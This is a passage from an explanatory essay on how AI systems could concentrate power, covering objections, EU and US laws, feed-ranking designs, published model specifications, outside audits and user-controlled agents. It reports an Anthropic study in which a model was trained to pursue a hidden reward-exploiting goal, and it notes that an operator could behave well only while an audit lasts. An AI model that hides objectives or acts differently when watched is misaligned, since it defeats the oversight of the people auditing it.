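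In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a scenario in which a small group ends up in charge. In her scenario, elections might continue while biased AI systems helped parties choose candidates that the big technology companies approved of. Voters without jobs would pick whoever offered the best benefits, and a few powerful people would settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. Economic dependence would leave voters with less leverage, and poor information would keep them from noticing.

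### Objections

The best-supported objection is that operators compete with one another. If many people already use several assistants, a company that treats its users badly risks losing them. But competition discourages only treatment that users notice and dislike. Most people in the book experiments missed the bias, and Claude's users gave higher ratings to some of the conversations that worried researchers most. Rival companies might therefore compete to offer more flattery and more ready-made decisions.

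People may also fight back when they do notice. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, organise and vote. Textile workers and farm labourers resisted machines in nineteenth-century England, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were.

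History only partly supports this objection. Jedlička concedes that the English machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Protest also works best against harm that people can see and blame on someone. WeTransfer's customers could read its new terms, but a voter cannot easily protest that an issue never appeared in their feed.

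A slow process should give society time to respond. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people will understand the problems much better once these appear, and could use AI to help solve them. He also expects that people exploited by AI will do visibly badly, and that others will learn from this to avoid the same products. He doubts that humans would lose their economic power, because they would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson calls these rough notes, but they identify steps in the argument that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves vague.

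*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that each of these answers is reasonable alone but depends on another part of society working. For example, taxes protect people only if the government still answers to them, and elections protect people only if voters can find out what is happening. The reply is strongest when the same cause weakens all these protections at once. It is less convincing if they fail at different speeds, because a court or newspaper that still works could help repair the rest.

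Davidson's main objection is that a deliberate seizure of power is more likely. He doubts that the few people who run leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if AI systems do what their owners want. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Hadshar also leans toward worrying more about deliberate actors, because they can adapt when others resist.

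The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Davidson accepts that even without a coup, ordinary competition could take power from most people while those who own and control AI keep theirs.

### When influence becomes control

Influence has become control when people cannot see it, cannot leave, cannot contest it, and cannot remove those who exercise it. "Cannot" here means that an ordinary person could not do it without unreasonable effort or sacrifice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly holds that handing tasks to AI is not disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. People also need to be able to see the influence, because otherwise they have no reason to leave, contest it, or remove those who exercise it.

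| System | See it? | Leave? | Contest it? | Remove those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's For You feed | Partly | Yes | Rarely | No, but governments can restrain them |
| Gemini on Android phones in the EU | Partly | Mostly | Mainly through regulators | No, but governments can restrain them |
| China's police platform in Xinjiang | Partly | No | No | No |

X publishes much of its ranking code, but few users could tell from their own feeds that a ranking weight had changed, and people whose posts lose reach often cannot find out why or appeal. The feed influences its users but does not control them. They can leave by switching to the chronological feed or another network, although the accounts they followed under the algorithm may still influence what they see. Leaving does not protect them from the feed's effects on other people, since someone who deletes X still lives under a government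 that other X users help elect.

Gemini also falls short of control, because its users can open a rival app whenever they like. In Zou's American survey, people who mainly used Gemini reported lower switching costs than those who mainly used other leading assistants. But rivals will not get the same access to Android until 2027, and a user who suspects a slanted answer has no easy way to prove it. Gemini could gain control if it became the agent that handled someone's shopping, messages and appointments, because leaving would then mean rebuilding much of their daily routine.

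The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang comes closest to meeting the whole test. Residents can see the cameras and checkpoints, but not why the system flags someone as "risky". They cannot opt out of police monitoring, the courts answer to the Communist Party, and no election can remove the party from power. The system counts as control even though people can see part of it, because a threat deters only those who know about it. Soft control doesn't need to be visible, and an operator that relies on it may lose influence once people notice.

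## Laws and designs that limit operators' control

Legislators and engineers have tried to make operators' influence easier to see, escape and contest. Most of their measures address only one form of control. For example, a ban on live face recognition does nothing about a slanted feed. Operators may also follow the wording of a rule while keeping most of their control.

### The EU's bans on surveillance

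The EU's AI Act has banned eight uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans bear directly on mass surveillance. Under one of them, on social scoring, an operator may not rate people on their behaviour or personality over time if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A housing office that rejected applicants because of their social media posts would break this rule. A bank can still refuse a loan to someone who has missed payments, because payment history is relevant to lending. According to Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI*, online shops can also offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, if the scheme is fair and everyone else keeps the standard options.

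An operator could try to keep using its scores by defining the setting broadly. A welfare office might argue that travel, spending and friendships all help reveal fraud. A court would then have to decide whether the data were related to fraud and whether the treatment was proportionate. Older laws can also limit scoring. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the welfare-scoring system SyRI on human rights grounds.

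The other ban stops police from using live biometric identification in public places, such as software that compares passers-by with a database of faces. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, which let police search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction, act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Those crimes must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any exception. Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

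These conditions leave several ways around the ban:

- **Recordings.** Police can film a protest and search the footage the next day. The act treats this as a high-risk use with its own rules, but does not ban it.
- **Sales.** The ban covers only the use of live systems, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains. A European company can still sell them abroad.
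- **National security.** The act's general exemption for national security also applies to the bans, according to DLA Piper (2025).

The delay in searching a recording may matter little to a protester, since police can still visit her once they identify her. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament showed how a government might use such a system when it banned Pride marches and let police identify participants by face recognition. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June.

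Nobody can yet say how well the bans work. Authorities gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026, according to de la Torre (2026) in *Europa ya puede multar por estos ocho usos prohibidos*. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May, national governments said they had too little practical experience to judge the bans, and some had not yet named the authorities that would enforce them. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. But each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that breaks a ban might not be fined.

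### US bills on purchased data

American reformers want to stop agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. The most detailed proposal is the US Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill led by Senator Ron Wyden. It would forbid federal law enforcement agencies to pay for Americans' personal data, and it anticipates several workarounds:

- Personal data would include codes that identify a device. ICE could no longer argue that it buys advertising codes and not names.
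- The ban would cover conclusions drawn from the data, so a broker could not sell a list of likely protesters in place of their locations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that brokers already sell federal agencies data and models that AI has put together.
- Access fees and licences would count as payment, which would affect subscriptions to platforms such as CLEAR.
- An agency could not get the data from another government body that had bought it, or use it as evidence.

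The bill has exceptions for background checks with consent, rewards for whistleblowers, and information that people have made public, other than location or biometric data. An agency could therefore still pay a company to analyse public posts, which may reveal a great deal about someone's politics. State and local police could keep buying location data as long as they published yearly figures on their purchases.

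The bill was in the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* describes a second bill that also addresses data brokers, the SAFE Act from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *Letter urging Fourth Amendment protections in FISA reauthorization* mentions that the House passed a ban on such purchases in the previous Congress, but the ban never became law. Montana closed the same loophole for its own agencies in 2025, and the results may eventually show how police adapt.

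Reformers have leverage because intelligence agencies want Congress to renew Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that court orders let collection continue only until March 17, 2027. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, while the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. In June, seven Republicans joined almost every Democrat in blocking an extension in the Senate (Common Dreams, 2026). By November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

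In 2024, a House amendment that would have required analysts to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for a particular American failed on a 212–212 tie. A rule that covers only such searches may already be out of date. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, quoted in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026), warns that AI could analyse the whole database without anyone entering an American's name. To prevent this, a law would have to restrict analysis as well as searches.

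Any of these rules would also need a way to catch violations. Intelligence agencies published their first report on data purchases in September 2026, with some figures on spending and use. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require federal police agencies to disclose their purchases too.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use personal data to predict a user's interests, a practice called profiling. A chronological feed is one way to comply.

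This makes it easier to leave a personalised feed, but people have to switch themselves, and most users of X in the seven-week experiment were on the default. An operator can also make switching inconvenient. Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to keep people on the feed they had chosen. Meta said it would appeal.

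An operator can slant a feed without profiling anyone, for example by showing all its users the same list of popular posts with those praising one candidate at the top. The act does require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their ranking systems, including risks to elections. But the platforms write the first assessment themselves, so regulators need outside evidence to challenge it.

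### Researchers' access to data

Since October 29, 2025, researchers studying such risks have been able to ask a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, then sends the platform a request. For example, a team could request data on how often X showed each party's posts, instead of reconstructing this from data collected in volunteers' browsers.

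Researchers also have a right to data that is already public, but some platforms have made that data hard to access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok two months earlier.

Access to an operator's records helps people see and contest bias, but does not remove it. An operator could also supply accurate records that omit the most useful detail, such as which posts a filter discarded before ranking began. Researchers couldn't ask about the filter unless they knew it existed.

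### Letting someone else rank the posts

Under third-party ranking, the platform would keep hosting posts, but users could choose another organisation to rank them. A local newspaper might rank news by relevance to the town, and a charity might rank abusive posts lower. If many rankers competed, no single change to a ranking formula could affect every user.

Third-party ranking is technically feasible. The browser extensions that reduced hostility between parties in earlier experiments were a form of it, and they worked without the platforms' help. Bluesky, a smaller social network, has let users choose feeds built by other people since 2023. But the extensions could not reach phone apps, so on most phones a third-party ranker would need the platform's cooperation, which the Digital Services Act does not require.

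A platform that cooperated with an outside ranker could still keep much of its control by choosing which posts the ranker received. If X gave the ranker only the 50 posts its own system had selected from a few thousand candidates, the ranker could reorder those posts but could not restore any that X had left out. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how posts are selected for ranking as well as their final order.

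Third-party rankers also need money, and may need to see private posts by a user's friends. If nearly everyone chose the same ranker, its operator would gain the power the platform had lost.

### Why the ban on manipulation may miss slanted answers

The AI Act also bans AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the text in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only when the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

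If a company secretly slanted its assistant on universal basic income, as researchers did in the eight-week experiment, the hidden instructions might well count as deceptive. But a regulator would struggle to prove the other elements of a violation, because the average shift in opinion was tiny and supporting a policy is not obviously a harm. It would be much easier to bring a case over a chatbot that tricked a pensioner into an unaffordable loan.

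The bans are unlikely to expand soon to cover political persuasion. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed further bans. One suggestion was to prohibit AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the European Commission concluded that this did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban.

### Published instructions and specifications

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's since the "white genocide" episode. Access to Grok's prompts helped outsiders look for the cause of its antisemitic posts in July 2025.

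Publishing a model's prompt is weaker protection against an operator that wants to hide a slant, because the operator could put the slant into the training data or publish one prompt and run another. Businesses that build products on the model also add their own instructions, which they rarely publish.

Some companies also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how they want a model to act across all its uses. They train models to follow these documents and can test whether the models do. Two of the best-known specifications discuss power directly.

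A September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation, or eroding participation in civic life. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have always needed, and asks Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts or elections can check it.

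If this training worked, it would restore some of the protection that governments lose when software replaces people who might refuse an order. A coup that needed an AI system's help could fail if the system refused. But the evidence so far is mixed at best. In tests, ChatGPT gave usable guidance for most direct requests for help with surveillance, despite OpenAI's stated limits. Many steps toward concentrated power also look like ordinary work, such as merging two databases or drafting new terms of service.

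The company that writes the specification can change it or train a model that does not follow it. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that dislikes one company's limits can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

### How outsiders can look for hidden bias

Outside auditors can test how an assistant behaves instead of relying on what its operator has published. The simplest method is to use software to send the assistant thousands of matched questions, such as the same question about a Democrat and a Republican, and check the answers for consistent differences.

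A rare slant takes more work to find, but the work is still practical. The assistant in the basic income experiment raised the subject in 3.4 per cent of conversations. If a neutral assistant did so in 1 per cent of similar conversations, an auditor would need about 580 conversations with each assistant for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Software could hold these conversations in a day. The auditor would still need to guess the right subject, and to pose as different kinds of users in case the assistant argued different sides to different people.

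In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access auditors need. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in how the model's answers were scored, so the test does not show that auditors would find a political slant as easily, but it suggests that auditors should be able to examine more than the public product.

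Operators have little reason to grant such access voluntarily. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists large-scale harmful manipulation among the risks providers should assess. Neither measure establishes a routine political audit of every popular assistant.

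An operator might also recognise an audit and behave well while it lasted, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Auditors could make this harder by studying conversations donated by real users.

Showing users several AI personas at once, each with its own perspective, could make one-sided framing less persuasive because users would have to compare answers. Ghosh and colleagues propose this approach but acknowledge that researchers have rarely evaluated such designs with real users. The same operator would usually control every persona, and could have them disagree about details while all omitting the same objection.

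### Agents that serve only the user

As an alternative to regulating each channel, people could deal with platforms through their own agents, which Kapoor and colleagues call "agent advocates". An advocate would act only for its user, unlike a platform agent. It would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, where a platform could not monitor it.

An advocate could visit several social networks and collect the posts its user cares about, without the advertisements. It could also connect friends who use different messaging apps. This would weaken lock-in, because people could try a new service without losing contact with everyone on the old one. If someone wanted to rent a flat, the advocate could deal directly with the owner's agent instead of going through a platform that profits from keeping them apart.

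Advocates would need three things that platforms now control or can obstruct.

The most basic safeguard is an independent AI model. A small company can build an agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would then depend on its supplier's prices and rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. But the companies that release these models may forbid uses that threaten their own business, and Chinese developers have to follow the Communist Party's rules. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public models as an alternative.

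Running the model takes computing power. An agent that processed 2 million tokens a day would cost about $60 a month at $1 per million tokens, or $6 at $0.10 per million. A platform can offer its own agent free and earn the money back from advertising or commissions, so poorer people may need subsidised computing to have advocates too.

Finally, advocates need interoperability, the ability to work with other companies' services. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents and perhaps require platforms to provide technical connections. The EU's orders on Android and WhatsApp move in this direction, although they help large rivals such as OpenAI as much as they help any advocate.

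Security is a serious objection to independent agents. Attackers can trick any agent, but a large platform can afford more security staff than a small developer. Criminals could also use independent agents for fraud or harassment, and no platform could shut them down. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that would link each agent to a responsible person or company, and clearinghouses that would check transactions for fraud and collusion. But whoever issued the credentials could become a new gatekeeper. Kapoor and colleagues think clearinghouses would not turn into platforms, because they would perform only one function.

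Engineers don't yet know how to ensure that an agent always acts in its user's interests, and a company that began by building agents that advocate for users might later start taking commissions. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents have an advantage over those projects because they can connect to existing platforms without waiting for everyone to move to new ones. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it at scale.

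### When governments decide what AI may say

A rule against manipulative AI requires officials to decide what counts as manipulation, and a government could use that authority to suppress criticism. China openly controls what generative AI may produce. Since August 2023, services offered to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines the state.

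A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets a test for which questions a model refuses. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including questions on China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on politics, because a model that refused all political questions would not comply.

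The US order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

| | China's rules | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Those selling language models to federal agencies |
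| Effect on ordinary users | Direct | Indirect |
| Main penalty | Fines or loss of the right to operate | Loss of the contract, and possibly the cost of replacing the model |
| Independent courts | No | Yes |

The American government can reasonably set some conditions on what it buys. A benefits office, for example, should not use a chatbot that secretly favours one political party. The order also lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, which is similar to what transparency advocates want.

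But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology and gives no comparable example from the right. Officials who apply it could treat a model's accurate answer about discrimination as bias. A more even-handed order would require disclosure of any deliberate slant, whichever side it favoured.

Both sets of rules can also affect people they don't formally cover. An American company that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model than to train a separate one for the government. Foreign developers who download Chinese models get the restrictions built into them. Developers have removed some of this censorship by retraining the models, though Kapoor and colleagues warn that this may not always be possible.

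Governments can also apply pressure without issuing a rule. American law allows officials to try to persuade a company to remove speech, but not to coerce the company into removing it. In June 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced the JAWBONE Act to prevent such coercion. Masnick (2026), in *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, notes that victims of this coercion currently have few remedies, and expects the Trump administration would face many lawsuits if the bill passed.
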